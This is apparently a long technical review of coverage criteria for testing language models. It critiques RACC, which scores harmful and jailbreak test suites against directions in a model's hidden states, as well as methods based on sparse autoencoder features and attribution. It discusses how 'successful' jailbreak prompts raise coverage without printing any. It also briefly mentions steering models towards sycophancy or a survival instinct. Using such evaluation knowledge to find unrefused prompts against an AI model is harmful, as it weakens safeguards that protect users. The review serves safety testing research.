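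For five of the top ten directions in Vicuna, Wei and colleagues looked at the OR-Bench prompts with the highest scores. These prompts concerned deception, workplace harassment, sexual content, weapons and self-harm. The top prompts for the first direction all involved deception, though they came from two different categories of the benchmark. Finding such a direction uncovered may therefore give a tester some idea of what to write next, which makes it more useful than finding an uncovered neuron. An uncovered pair of directions or section of a range gives the tester less to go on.

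In one of two practical trials in the first version of the paper, the tester starts with 200 harmful prompts and selects more from a pool that is 50% new harmful prompts, 40% rewordings and 10% harmless prompts. The tester accepts a prompt if it raises coverage by more than a set amount. On SORRY-Bench, 70% of the prompts accepted using the average of all six RACC criteria were new harmful ones, compared with 39% for the neuron average. On OR-Bench, the figures were 67% and 50%. Random selection would give 50%, so the neuron average was worse than chance on SORRY-Bench and no better than chance on OR-Bench.

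The second trial used a mixed pool of successful and failed prompts. Of the prompts selected with the RACC average, 83% were successful on SORRY-Bench and 71% on OR-Bench, compared with 53% and 47% of those selected with the neuron average.

In both trials, Wei and colleagues set the acceptance threshold at 0.01 for RACC and 0.0005 for the neuron average, after what they call simple calibration. A stricter threshold usually selects fewer and more unusual prompts. Taking the same number of prompts with each method would be fairer.

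### How stable the results are

Three of the paper's tests of RACC's sensitivity to its settings include the default setting. Together with the main comparison, they give four results for Vicuna on SORRY-Bench that should be roughly the same. Each figure is the increase in coverage averaged over the six criteria:

| Experiment | Further prompts | Harmless prompts | Successful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
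| Main comparison | 7.6% | 1.0% | 7.6% |
| Size of the calibration set | 5.8% | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| Number of directions | 7.7% | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| Settings of each criterion | 7.5% | 1.3% | 4.5% |

Harmless prompts add the least in every experiment, with increases from 0.2% to 5.0%. Successful prompts add clearly more than ordinary ones in one experiment, about the same in two, and clearly less in the last.

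That last experiment varied one setting of each criterion, giving 36 comparisons on Vicuna across the two benchmarks. In Wei and colleagues' revised results, successful prompts increased coverage less than ordinary prompts did in 29 comparisons, equally in three and more in only four. Yet they write that the increase from successful prompts "consistently and substantially exceeds" the increase from ordinary prompts. That claim fits the first version of the paper, which averaged over three models and found that successful prompts added more coverage in 17 of 18 comparisons. The revised results support the second principle much better, with harmless prompts adding less coverage than ordinary ones in 31 of the 36 comparisons.

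In the same results, coverage depends heavily on which prompts happen to be in a suite. Replacing plain prompts with successful ones raised coverage in 30 of the 36 comparisons, which supports the third principle. But in 20 of them, replacing prompts raised coverage more than adding successful ones without removing any. This cannot happen if both suites contain the same successful prompts, because removing the other prompts cannot raise coverage. The suites must therefore contain different samples of successful prompts, and the differences between samples are often as large as the effect the experiment is meant to measure.

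Wei and colleagues also offer an automatic version, AdaRACC, which derives each setting from the calibration set. For example, it sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of the calibration scores, which should help with a model like Qwen. But it then limits the result to the range they had already tested, so a model with very large scores could still saturate. On Vicuna, with these automatic settings, successful prompts added less coverage than ordinary ones in ten of twelve comparisons.

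The size of the calibration set matters too. With ten calibration prompts, successful prompts raised coverage by 0.7% and ordinary ones by 1.7%. With 20, successful prompts raised it more, as they should, by 4.6% compared with 3.7%, and the gap grew with 50 and 100. Wei and colleagues conclude that the method does not need a large or carefully chosen set. But a smaller set also changes the list of targets, because ten hidden states can differ from their average in at most nine independent directions. With one hidden state per prompt, 100 prompts give at most 99 directions, yet one of the experiments used 128. Either that experiment used several hidden states per prompt, or at least 29 of its directions corresponded to no variation in the data.

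### What the directions measure

Principal component analysis on harmful prompts finds how those prompts differ from one another, which may not be what separates them from harmless ones. In the small example above, all four harmful prompts have 10 as their second number. Suppose that harmless prompts have 0 there, so this number alone shows whether a prompt is harmful. The components leave it out because it never varies in the calibration set. A harmless prompt with the state (9, 0) then gets a score of 4, the same score as the harmful prompt with (9, 10).

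Comparing harmful and harmless prompts avoids this. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of how safety failures develop as a model writes its answer, subtracts the average hidden state of harmless prompts from that of harmful ones. The result is a single direction whose positive end means "more like a harmful prompt". It would give one target instead of 64, so it could not measure variety, but a tester could use it to screen out harmless prompts before measuring coverage along the other directions.

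If RACC's directions do not separate harmful from harmless prompts, the source of the prompts might explain why harmless ones raise its coverage so little. Wei and colleagues took the calibration set from the same benchmark as the test suite and favored prompts that had succeeded against the model. The harmful tests therefore resemble the calibration prompts in subject and style, and the successful tests resemble them even more. The harmless prompts come from an unrelated collection and probably differ from each other in ways that the 64 directions do not capture. Harmful prompts from another benchmark might raise coverage as little as the harmless ones do.

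*OR-Bench* was available as a harder test of the second principle. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's page on the benchmark, it pairs its toxic prompts with harmless ones on sensitive subjects, which models tend to refuse by mistake. Because the harmless prompts resemble harmful ones in subject, they would show whether RACC responds to harm or only to the topics around it.

One of Wei and colleagues' examples suggests that RACC responds to topics. The OR-Bench prompt that raised Vicuna's pair coverage most asked how the model protects user data from hackers. The question is harmless, though it comes from the toxic set. It scored above 2.5 on 24 directions and so covered 276 pairs, or 14% of the total. They explain the high score by the overlap of data theft, deception and general harm. That may be right, but by their second principle this prompt should not have added any coverage.

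### Positive and negative scores

The sign of a principal component is arbitrary. In the small example, (−1, 0) describes the same axis as (1, 0), and software may return either. With (−1, 0), the prompt at (9, 10) would score −4 instead of 4. Under the published formula, only positive scores can exceed a threshold, so coverage could depend on which sign the software returns. In the example with three directions, prompt 2 scores −6 on direction 3 and does not cover it. If the software reversed that direction, the score would be 6, and threshold coverage would rise from 1/3 to 2/3 with the same prompts.

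Wei and colleagues may have used absolute values in practice. They describe the score as the "magnitude" of a projection, and AdaRACC sets its thresholds from absolute values. Their example for intensity coverage also suggests this. In it, a prompt's scores all fall in the lowest section of the range, which they interpret as weak activation. With signed scores, that section would contain the most negative values, so the prompt would be far from the average.

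Taking absolute values makes coverage independent of a direction's sign, but it also treats the two ends of the direction as the same. If prompts about weapons have large positive scores on a direction and prompts about self-harm have large negative ones, a suite with only one of these subjects covers the direction completely. Wei and colleagues show the prompts with the highest scores on each direction but not those with the lowest, so it is unclear what this would hide.

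Another result is hard to reconcile with either reading of the formula. When only the highest-scoring direction for each prompt counted, coverage in Vicuna was 1/64 for every suite on both benchmarks, so the same direction must have ranked first for every prompt, including the harmless and the successful ones. This should not happen with scores that average zero over the calibration set, unless the tests differ greatly from the calibration prompts. Possibly the average was not subtracted when the tests were scored, which would add a constant to each direction's score. At the default setting, which counts the top two directions, only the second could then distinguish between prompts.

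### Small models and an old benchmark

Vicuna-7B and Llama-2 date from 2023 and Qwen-2.5 from 2024. The largest model Wei and colleagues tested was a 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna. On SORRY-Bench, successful prompts raised its coverage by 7.9%, compared with 1.4% for ordinary ones, but rewordings raised it by 2.6%, so RACC did not satisfy the first principle in this test. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how RACC works on much larger models. RACC also requires access to hidden states, which the companies behind the leading models do not give to outside testers.

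Stanford AIMS Lab's *SORRY-Bench* page lists the benchmark as saturated, which fits the refusal rates that Moshood and colleagues found. This is a problem for RACC because Wei and colleagues prefer successful prompts for the calibration set. If a current model refuses 95% of SORRY-Bench's 440 basic prompts, only 22 succeed. A developer could fill the rest of the calibration set with refused prompts, but the directions would then mostly describe differences among requests that the model already handles safely.

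## Sparse autoencoder features as targets

RACC's 64 directions cover only harmful requests. To find out what a general test suite leaves out, a tester needs many more targets, ideally one for every concept the model represents. Neurons do not provide one target per concept, because a neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts, and a model may represent more concepts than it has neurons.

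### More concepts than neurons

Suppose a hidden state consists of two neurons' activations, which can be negative, and the model represents three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart:

- cooking: (0.87, 0.5)
- law: (−0.87, 0.5)
- football: (0, −1)

A text that involves a concept with strength 2 produces twice that concept's direction:

| Text about | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 1.7 | 1 |
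| Law | −1.7 | 1 |
| Football | 0 | −2 |

At a threshold of 0, the cooking text covers both neurons, so a suite can reach 100% neuron coverage without any law or football text. Neuron 2 is active for both cooking and law, and neither neuron is active for football.

Researchers call this arrangement superposition. It works as long as few concepts occur together. A text with equal amounts of all three would produce (0, 0), the same state as a text with none of them.

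### Separating the concepts

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to undo this mixing. It takes a hidden state h from a language model, whose own weights stay fixed, and computes one activation for each of many features. The encoder computes the activations z, and the decoder uses them to rebuild the hidden state:

z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

W_e and W_d are tables of weights, and b_e and b_d are biases. Each feature's direction in the hidden state is its column of W_d. Training adjusts the weights and biases so that ĥ comes close to h while only a few features are active. One way to keep most features inactive is to minimise the error plus a penalty on the activations, ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|z_i|, where a larger λ leaves fewer features active. Another is to keep the K largest activations and set the rest to zero. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, learned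 65,536 features from hidden states of 4,096 numbers and kept 20 per token.

In the example, suppose the encoder and decoder both use the three concept directions as weights and have no biases. The cooking text scores 2 on cooking and −1 on each of the others. ReLU sets the negative scores to zero, so z = (2, 0, 0), and the decoder recovers the hidden state exactly. The cooking text now covers one target out of three instead of two out of two. A text with both cooking and law at strength 2 has the hidden state (0, 2), which gives z = (1, 1, 0). The right features are active, but at half their strength.

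Training a sparse autoencoder produces features without labels. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, labelled 36,864 features of SmolLM2, a small language model, with the usual method. For each feature, they collected the 16 contexts in which it was most active, marked the token where the activation occurred, and asked another language model for a short description. One feature has a clear description, about keyboard keys such as Ctrl and Alt. Another's description combines file extensions, the M in "M.V.P." and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal". Sparse features can evidently mix unrelated things, as neurons do, though researchers hope they do so less often.

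### Scoring a benchmark feature by feature

Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, use these features to look for two kinds of gap. A benchmark gap is a concept that a benchmark barely exercises, and a model gap is a concept on which a model does badly. They first average a feature's activation over the tokens of each test, so that long tests do not count for more. Call this average s_ci for feature c and test i, and let m_i be the model's score on the test, from 0 to 1. Then

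coverage of c = Σ_i s_ci / (the same sum, averaged over all features)

performance on c = Σ_i m_i s_ci / Σ_i s_ci

Performance is thus an average of test scores that gives more weight to tests on which the feature is more active. For a set of benchmarks, the tester computes both numbers on each benchmark and averages each number across the set.

Take a suite of three tests and a dictionary of four features:

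| Test | Arithmetic | Dates | Code | Refusing a request | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many eggs are left? | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| What is the date 30 days after 1 March? | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Write a loop that prints a word | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Coverage** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| **Performance** | 0.67 | 0 | 1 | undefined | |

The activations for the four features add up to 6, 3, 3 and 0, an average of 3, so arithmetic, at 6, has twice the average coverage. The refusal feature never activates, which makes it a benchmark gap. Dates are a model gap, based on one wrong answer. That answer also lowers the arithmetic score, although the model may have added correctly but used the wrong number of days for March.

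The coverage score measures balance, so it can fall as the suite grows. A fourth test with an activation of 8 on code would raise the average to 5 and lower the score for dates from 1 to 0.6, though the suite still contains the same question about dates. The score is therefore not a coverage criterion under the principles of Kim and colleagues. The share of features active on at least one test, here three out of four, would satisfy those principles.

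### What ten benchmarks leave out

Bohacek and colleagues studied five open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Their main suite had ten benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. In Llama 3.1 8B, a few features accounted for much of the coverage. A feature for English football and one for the start of a new conversation had some of the highest coverage. Features for the assistant's own conduct, such as keeping professional boundaries in role-play, had some of the lowest. The whole suite missed 314 features, about 1%, including one whose label describes an assistant explaining its limitations.

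Nine of the ten benchmarks each missed at least 30% of the features, but most of these omissions are harmless. A language model judged only 4.9% of Llama's features relevant to WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what pronouns refer to, and 34.5% relevant to Vectara, which tests whether its summaries are factual. The more interesting omissions are features that belong to a benchmark's subject. For example, Social IQA, which asks about social situations, never activated a feature for instructions about how someone should behave.

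The low coverage of assistant conduct may be partly an artefact of the published definition, which uses activations from a test's input and not from the model's answer. A feature for something an assistant writes therefore has little chance to become active. However, Bohacek and colleagues included the answers when they analysed conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, and a feature for rejecting inappropriate requests still had some of the lowest coverage.

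A feature can also be inactive even when the tests cover the concept in its label. For the DeepSeek model, one feature missing from the whole suite is labelled "mathematical reasoning and trigonometry", yet two of the ten benchmarks consist of mathematics problems. Either the label is too broad or other features were active on those problems instead. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge in an earlier version of their paper that a specific feature can absorb cases that should belong to a more general one.

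The best evidence that the benchmark gaps are real comes from two cases that people could check without the autoencoder. In SWE-Bench, which asks models to fix bugs in real software, compilation and computer security were among the least covered features of Qwen3-4B, and none of the benchmark's twelve projects is a compiler or a security tool. In MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, the feature for Cuba almost never occurred together with the one for invasions, and a search of the questions found none about the Cuban Missile Crisis. The second case needed more human judgement. Qwen's dictionary has at least 159,000 features and therefore over 12 billion pairs, nearly all of which would be absent from any benchmark, so someone had to notice that this pair was meaningful.

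Dropping a random fifth of the tests changed the scores little, with a standard deviation of 0.025 for coverage in Llama. But a feature counts as missing when its coverage is below e^−5, or about 0.007, which is smaller than that standard deviation, so we can't tell from this result whether the list of missing features would stay the same.

### Whether the model gaps are weaknesses

Llama's worst features concerned polite refusals, dates and durations, palindromes, addition and appeals to intuition. Bohacek and colleagues take the overlap between these features and known weaknesses of language models as validation. I would be much more careful with the refusals, if only because none of the ten benchmarks consists of requests a model should refuse.

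A low score for that feature means the model answered other questions wrongly while the feature was active. The same list includes a feature for adjusting image contrast, although this Llama model only processes text. Bohacek and colleagues found that image metadata and editing tutorials had activated it. They also warn that a feature may score badly because it is active on the hardest questions.

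They compared their model gaps with those from two existing tools, garak and AutoDetect, which probe a model with prompts in fixed categories. A language model matched each category to features. The method recovered every gap that the tools had found, except for one of AutoDetect's in Llama. The full counts make this much less impressive:

| Tool and model | Categories | Gaps according to the tool | Gaps according to the features |
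|---|---|---|---|
| garak, Llama | 11 | 3 | 9 |
| garak, Gemma | 11 | 9 | 11 |
| AutoDetect, Llama | 116 | 43 | 115 |
| AutoDetect, Gemma | 116 | 43 | 116 |

A method that reports a gap in every category will recover any list of gaps. In Gemma, the comparison counts more than 10,000 of about 16,000 features as model gaps. This count is also hard to reconcile with the published definition, which requires a performance below about 0.007, because a feature can score that low only if it is active almost exclusively on questions the model fails.

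Bohacek and colleagues tested one model gap directly. Qwen3-4B had a low score on a feature for foreign languages and names, so they wrote a logic puzzle about two people and ran it ten times without names and ten times with the names Omar and Mahmoud. The model was right eight times without the names and three times with them. If the names had no effect, a difference this large would still arise about 7% of the time. There was no version with English names, so the difficulty might come from having names at all. But this is the right kind of test, because it changes the concept and keeps the rest of the question the same.

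### Feature Activation Coverage

Li and colleagues use features to choose training data. Their measure, Feature Activation Coverage (FAC), compares a dataset with a larger collection of texts from the same field, which they call the anchor set. A feature counts as active in a dataset if its highest activation on any token of any text exceeds a threshold δ:

FAC = (relevant features active in the dataset) / (relevant features active in the anchor set)

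Suppose the task is to detect toxic requests, and the anchor set activates relevant features for robbery, cheating, threats and insults. A dataset that activates only robbery and insults has an FAC of 50%, and its missing features are cheating and threats. (As printed, the numerator could also include relevant features that the anchor set never activates, which would allow values above 100%.)

The method then fills the gaps:

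1. GPT-4o mini reads the ten text spans that activate each feature most strongly, summarises them, and rates the feature's relevance to the task as "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" or "No". Li and colleagues drop the features with a "No".
2. They list the relevant features that are active in the anchor set but not in the starting data.
3. For each missing feature, a language model writes a few texts from the summary. The autoencoder picks out one that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly.
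4. The language model sees this pair as an example and writes more texts. Li and colleagues keep those that activate the feature most.

For toxicity, the relevant features included one for cheating in exams and one for robbery and burglary. A feature active on the word "According" was irrelevant. Two human annotators agreed that 84% to 86% of the features GPT-4o mini selected were relevant, depending on the task. They looked only at those features, so the audit did not measure how many relevant ones the model had missed.

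The toxicity task had 214 missing features and ended up with 200 new texts. Instruction following had 2,004 and ended up with 2,000. Li and colleagues trained Llama models on these texts and on equally many from seven other methods of generating data:

| Task and measure | Baseline | Full human dataset | Best other method | FAC method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic requests, area under the precision-recall curve | 39.0% | 49.6% | 58.8% | 62.6% |
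| Predicting which answer people prefer, accuracy | 62.9% | 71.2% | 72.8% | 76.2% |
| Following instructions, wins against GPT-4 Turbo | 1.8% | 5.2% | 11.1% | 21.3% |

The paper also reports gains in steering a model towards or away from sycophancy and a survival instinct. These gains deserve less weight because they rest on only three generated examples, and the baseline for sycophancy varied by 38 points between runs. The 2,000 texts did about as well on instruction following as 300,000 from an earlier method called Magpie.

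FAC correlated with performance on every task, with correlations from 0.72 for instruction following to 0.95 for toxicity. In a more convincing experiment, Li and colleagues kept the number of new toxicity texts at 200 and varied how many of the missing features they covered. Performance rose with the share of missing features covered, so the amount of data cannot explain the gain. Exactly which features are on the list seems to matter less. When the researchers flipped 20% of the relevance labels at random, the new list of missing features had a Jaccard similarity of 67% with the original, but the toxicity score fell by only 2.9 points.

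### Exact by definition

Li and colleagues state that sparse features measure coverage exactly, whereas older methods only approximate it. The older method in their proof turns each text into a list of numbers, groups the texts into clusters, and counts a feature as covered if the dataset includes a text from the cluster where that feature usually occurs. The method makes errors because a dataset can include such a text without activating the feature.

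The proof is valid, but its result follows from how Li and colleagues define coverage. They count a feature as covered if the data activate it, and they measure each method's error by its disagreement with that definition. If they had defined coverage by clusters, the clusters would have been exact and the features an approximation. The proposition does not show whether the features correspond to the concepts a tester cares about.

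In the three-concept example, an autoencoder that keeps only one feature per token can miss a concept that the text involves. A token that involves cooking at strength 2 and law at strength 1.5 has activations of 1.25 for cooking and 0.5 for law, so the autoencoder keeps only the cooking feature. The feature count correctly records the law feature as inactive, even though the text concerns law. Real autoencoders keep more features, 20 per token in this case, but the limit still makes one feature's activity depend on how strong the others are.

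FAC depends on the threshold δ. The generated toxicity data had an FAC of 45.8% at δ = 1, while the unaltered method reached 81.8% in the experiment with wrong labels, which presumably used the default threshold of 0. Even if both numbers are exact, a tester would not know which one describes the data. FAC also cannot identify a concept as missing if nothing in the anchor set activates it.

### From training data to tests

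Auditing a benchmark, selecting training data and testing a model call for different evidence. An audit is useful if it finds subjects the benchmark should have included, such as compilers in SWE-Bench. Training data are useful if they improve the model. Tests have to expose failures, and neither study shows that a test suite exposes more failures when it activates more features. If a model already handled every text about burglary correctly, a new burglary test would raise feature coverage without exposing a failure.

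*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares two language models by how well each predicts the words of existing texts, and uses this performance data to learn the features. For every word, it combines 768 numbers from a separate model, Longformer, which describe the word in its context, with the probability that each of the two compared models gave the word. A sparse autoencoder learns 3,000 features from these 770 numbers. *BehaviorBox* scales up the two probabilities so that they make up 70% of the input's magnitude, because the autoencoder could otherwise ignore them. It keeps a feature only if the two models differ enough on the words that activate it most.

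On about 80 million words, the chat version of Llama 2 7B predicted text considerably worse overall than the base version. But it did better on 17 of the 26 features that separated the two, many of them related to narrative style, web markup and common phrases. An average over the whole collection would have hidden this. The method needs only the probabilities from the models it compares, not their hidden states.

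Tjuatja and Neubig tested whether such differences carry over to the models' own writing. They chose eight strings, such as tabs and commas, from the features that separated Llama 2 13B from OLMo 2 13B, and let both models write freely. Six of the strings were significantly more frequent in the output of the model that had predicted them better. Three of those six had p-values of 0.02 or 0.03, which is weak evidence when there are eight tests.

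A feature of this kind marks a difference between two models, not necessarily a fault in either. For example, a model that predicts tabs poorly may still write good prose. To turn these features into tests, someone has to write inputs that activate them and decide what the correct outputs are. The logic puzzle about Omar and Mahmoud had a correct answer, but most features in these dictionaries have no correct output already defined.

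## How to choose which components matter

Every method so far starts from a list of components that the tester has to choose. The tester picks a unit to count, a layer to look in, a way of interpreting it, a cut-off for importance, a way of dividing up the behaviour of the components that pass the cut-off, and the data used to calculate all this.

| Method | Unit | Layer | Interpretation | Cut-off | Division | Data |
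|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepImportance | neuron | one, usually the last hidden layer | relevance propagation | the m neurons with the most relevance | combinations of activation clusters | training set |
| Neuron Path Coverage | set of neurons in each layer | all below the output | relevance propagation | α for single paths, β for merged ones | 200 buckets per layer and path | training set |
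| Causal coverage | link between two neurons | several | causal discovery | an independence test | link present or absent | the test suite, compared with a reference graph |
| DeepStellar | region of a hidden state | the recurrent layer | principal component analysis | the first k directions | m intervals per direction | training set |
| RACC | direction in a hidden state | four middle layers | principal component analysis | 64 directions, each with a score threshold | sections, clusters or pairs | 100 harmful prompts |
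| Feature Activation Coverage | sparse autoencoder feature | the autoencoder's layer | autoencoder, plus labels from a language model | relevance rating and threshold δ | active or inactive | anchor set |

Each choice can change the coverage score even when the tests stay the same. The earlier experiments showed this for four choices: the layer and cut-off in DeepImportance, and the unit and fineness of division in DeepStellar.

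Coverage depends on both the interpretation method and the training data. Suppose two test photographs give neuron A activations of 5 and 5, and neuron B activations of 0 and 3. In the training data, A's activations cluster around 0 and 5, and B's around 0 and 3. A tester who keeps A because it is more active gets 50% coverage, since the photographs reach only one of its two clusters. A tester who keeps B because it contributes more to the decision gets 100%. If the training data also include night scenes in which B reaches 10, B has a third cluster and its coverage drops to 67%.

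A coverage figure therefore means little unless the tester reports all six choices with it. The tester can also make those choices to get a high figure.

### Checks on attribution methods

DeepImportance and Neuron Path Coverage both depend on relevance propagation, an attribution method, to pick the right neurons. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) describes a simple way to check such methods, which is to replace some or all of a network's weights with random values and see whether the explanation changes. An explanation that stays the same is unlikely to explain a decision that depended on the original weights.

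Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that several popular versions of relevance propagation fail this check. In VGG-16, one version gave almost the same explanation for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel". The cause is a rule that passes on only positive contributions. Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to one neuron below and 40% to the other:

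| Steps back from the output | All relevance starts at "cat" | All relevance starts at "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100%, 0% | 0%, 100% |
| 1 | 60%, 40% | 40%, 60% |
| 2 | 52%, 48% | 48%, 52% |
| 3 | 50.4%, 49.6% | 49.6%, 50.4% |

After three steps, the starting class hardly matters. In general, the product of many non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which maps every starting vector to the same direction.

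Negative contributions can prevent this. If the shares are 150% and −50%, two steps turn (100%, 0%) into (250%, −150%), and the two classes stay far apart. The rule in the DeepImportance paper keeps negative contributions, and Sixt and colleagues exempt it from their criticism. DeepImportance also usually needs only one step back from the output. Neuron Path Coverage goes back through every layer, so a tester who uses it should check which rule the software applies.

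The best objection to these checks is that they rank methods poorly. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that pure noise scores extremely well, because two random explanations never resemble each other. They also point out that randomising the later layers should leave part of an explanation unchanged. For example, if the early layers filter out a patch of grass, it stays irrelevant whatever the later layers do.

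Binder and colleagues then blurred parts of images and measured how well each method predicted the effect on the output. Several versions of relevance propagation did much better than gradient-based methods, including multiplying the input by the gradient. Binder co-wrote the paper that introduced relevance propagation, but that doesn't weaken the argument about noise.

The two studies give mixed evidence about DeepImportance. In a ReLU network, its basic rule amounts to multiplying the input by the gradient, which passes the check by Sixt and colleagues but did comparatively badly in the blurring test. However, both studies scored pixels, while DeepImportance selects neurons. The masking experiments with Neuron Path Coverage are more direct evidence about neurons, and they mostly supported relevance propagation.

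### When the rankings disagree

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four benchmarks, in which the median rank correlations were below 0.5. It warns against reading too much into this, because two methods may calculate different quantities, in which case there is no reason to expect their rankings to agree. A fair comparison needs the same output score, the same units and the same baseline input.

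*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares two methods of scoring components. Both estimate the effect of replacing a component's activation with its value on a slightly altered prompt, one using gradients and the other a relevance propagation signal. Across several language models and six tasks, their scores for attention heads and feed-forward blocks had an average rank correlation of only 0.36.

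The lists of important components produced by different methods had a Jaccard similarity of 0.23, and 0.16 for single neurons. The gradient method's lists for two different tasks had a similarity of 0.56, so changing the method changed the list more than changing the task did.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026), however, reports that methods largely agree on the key attention heads in a well-studied GPT-2 task, where the model must work out which person in a sentence receives something. The exception was one head that some methods ranked high, while other methods and even direct interventions ranked it among the lowest. Agreement may be easier here because researchers have analysed this task closely and the ranking covers only 157 components.

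Testers also have grounds for preferring some scores to others. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) compares eight ways of scoring neurons, and its results support combining a neuron's activation with how sensitive the prediction is to that activation. Relevance in the layer below the output combines the two, since it multiplies activation by weight.

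Even a single method may not agree with itself. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, ranked the feed-forward neurons of a small reasoning model by how much the loss rose without them. Mishra did this separately on two halves of a calibration set and compared the rankings:

| Neurons removed together | Rank correlation between the halves |
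|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 3 | −0.37 |
| 30 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.78 |

A single neuron's effect was too small to distinguish from rounding error. Adding up individual effects also doesn't predict the effect of removing neurons together. Removing a group of 100 neurons raised the loss in 90% of the 50 groups tested, even though the members' individual effects summed to a negative number in every group. A list of the six most important neurons in such a model would be close to arbitrary. DeepImportance may not have this problem in the last hidden layer of LeNet-5, which has only 84 neurons, but checking would require repeating the ranking on two halves of the training data.

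Mishra also found that it matters which tokens are used to score attention heads. A reasoning model usually writes its answer before the final answer line, so removing a head hardly affects how well the model predicts that line. When Mishra pruned the lowest-ranked heads from two models with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy was 27.6 and 32.2 percentage points lower with heads scored on the final answer than with heads scored on the reasoning. The results for two larger models were inconclusive. Anyone basing a coverage criterion on how important components are to a language model's output would also have to choose which tokens to score.

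### Whether learned features are the model's own units

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) argues that sparse autoencoders, which are meant to find the concepts a model really uses, do not produce a canonical set of units. A canonical set, as the paper defines it, is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further.

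One example is a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder may learn six features, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one may learn nine, one for each combination, because a blue square then needs one active feature instead of two. A test suite containing a blue square, a red circle and a green triangle covers all six features of the small autoencoder but only three of the nine in the larger one, so its coverage is 100% or 33% depending on which autoencoder is used.

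"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" reports two problems with dictionaries of features from GPT-2. The first is that a small dictionary can miss information. When features from a dictionary of 1,536 were added to one of 768, some of them, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure", improved the reconstruction of the model's activations. The second is that many features in a much larger dictionary were compounds. A feature for Einstein, for example, could be broken down into parts for science, famous people and Germany.

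Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should try several dictionary sizes and pick the one that suits the task. That is reasonable for testing, where a list of targets can be useful without being the only correct one. A tester who worries about interactions may even prefer the nine combinations. But the tester should defend the dictionary size as a choice instead of presenting the coverage figure as a fact about the model.

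A more serious doubt is whether training finds meaningful features at all. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values or held close to them. These did about as well as ordinary ones on a standard score of interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90) and on editing a model's knowledge (0.73 compared with 0.72). The mildest version is only partly random, however. It keeps each direction's cosine similarity with its random start at 0.8 or more, so training can still determine up to 36% of the direction's squared length.

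In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that features separated concepts better than the models' own neurons did, across two language models and five datasets. This is compatible with the earlier finding, which compared trained features with partly random ones rather than with neurons. Features may be better targets than neurons even if much of their advantage comes from the large number of sparse directions rather than from finding the right ones.

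Results on practical tasks are less encouraging. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on features for 113 tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. Adding these classifiers to a set of ordinary ones did not consistently improve results, even when data was scarce or the classes were very unequal in size.

### Features that miss their own concept

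A feature labelled "watermelon" might be active on some texts about watermelons but not others. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. They gave a language model texts that activate a feature, asked it for ten similar texts, and counted how many of those also activated the feature.

Of 1,347 features with clear interpretations in a million-feature autoencoder, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. Differences between the new texts and the original examples did not explain these failures. People judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it.

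An insensitive feature creates a false gap in a coverage report, because its target stays uncovered even though the suite includes the concept. The problem affects only about 6% of the interpretable features in this sample, and additional tests can reduce it. If a feature responds to 20% of relevant texts, ten independent texts cover it 89% of the time. Tian and colleagues also found that features in wider autoencoders were less sensitive on average, so a tester who enlarges the dictionary to find more specific gaps should expect more false ones.

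The opposite error occurs when a feature is active but its concept is absent. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined features that the usual selection method would associate with reasoning. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features whose activations differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text. When they inserted a few of the words or phrases that most strongly activate each feature into ordinary text, between 45% and 90% of the features responded.

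A language model helped examine 248 of the remaining features. It guessed what each feature detects, wrote texts that contain no reasoning but should activate the feature, and paraphrased reasoning texts so that they should not activate it. Every feature failed this test for detecting reasoning. Some responded to openings such as "Let's break down", so a recipe that starts this way could count as covering a test target labelled "reasoning".

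However, the test is very strict, because the language model had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind. Even a good feature that responds to 80% of reasoning texts would produce three misses in about 15 paraphrases. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that reasoning may be spread over many features, which their method would not detect. Their results are a good reason to doubt labels for broad abilities, but are much less informative about labels for concrete subjects, such as burglary or compilers.

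### Readable, active and influential

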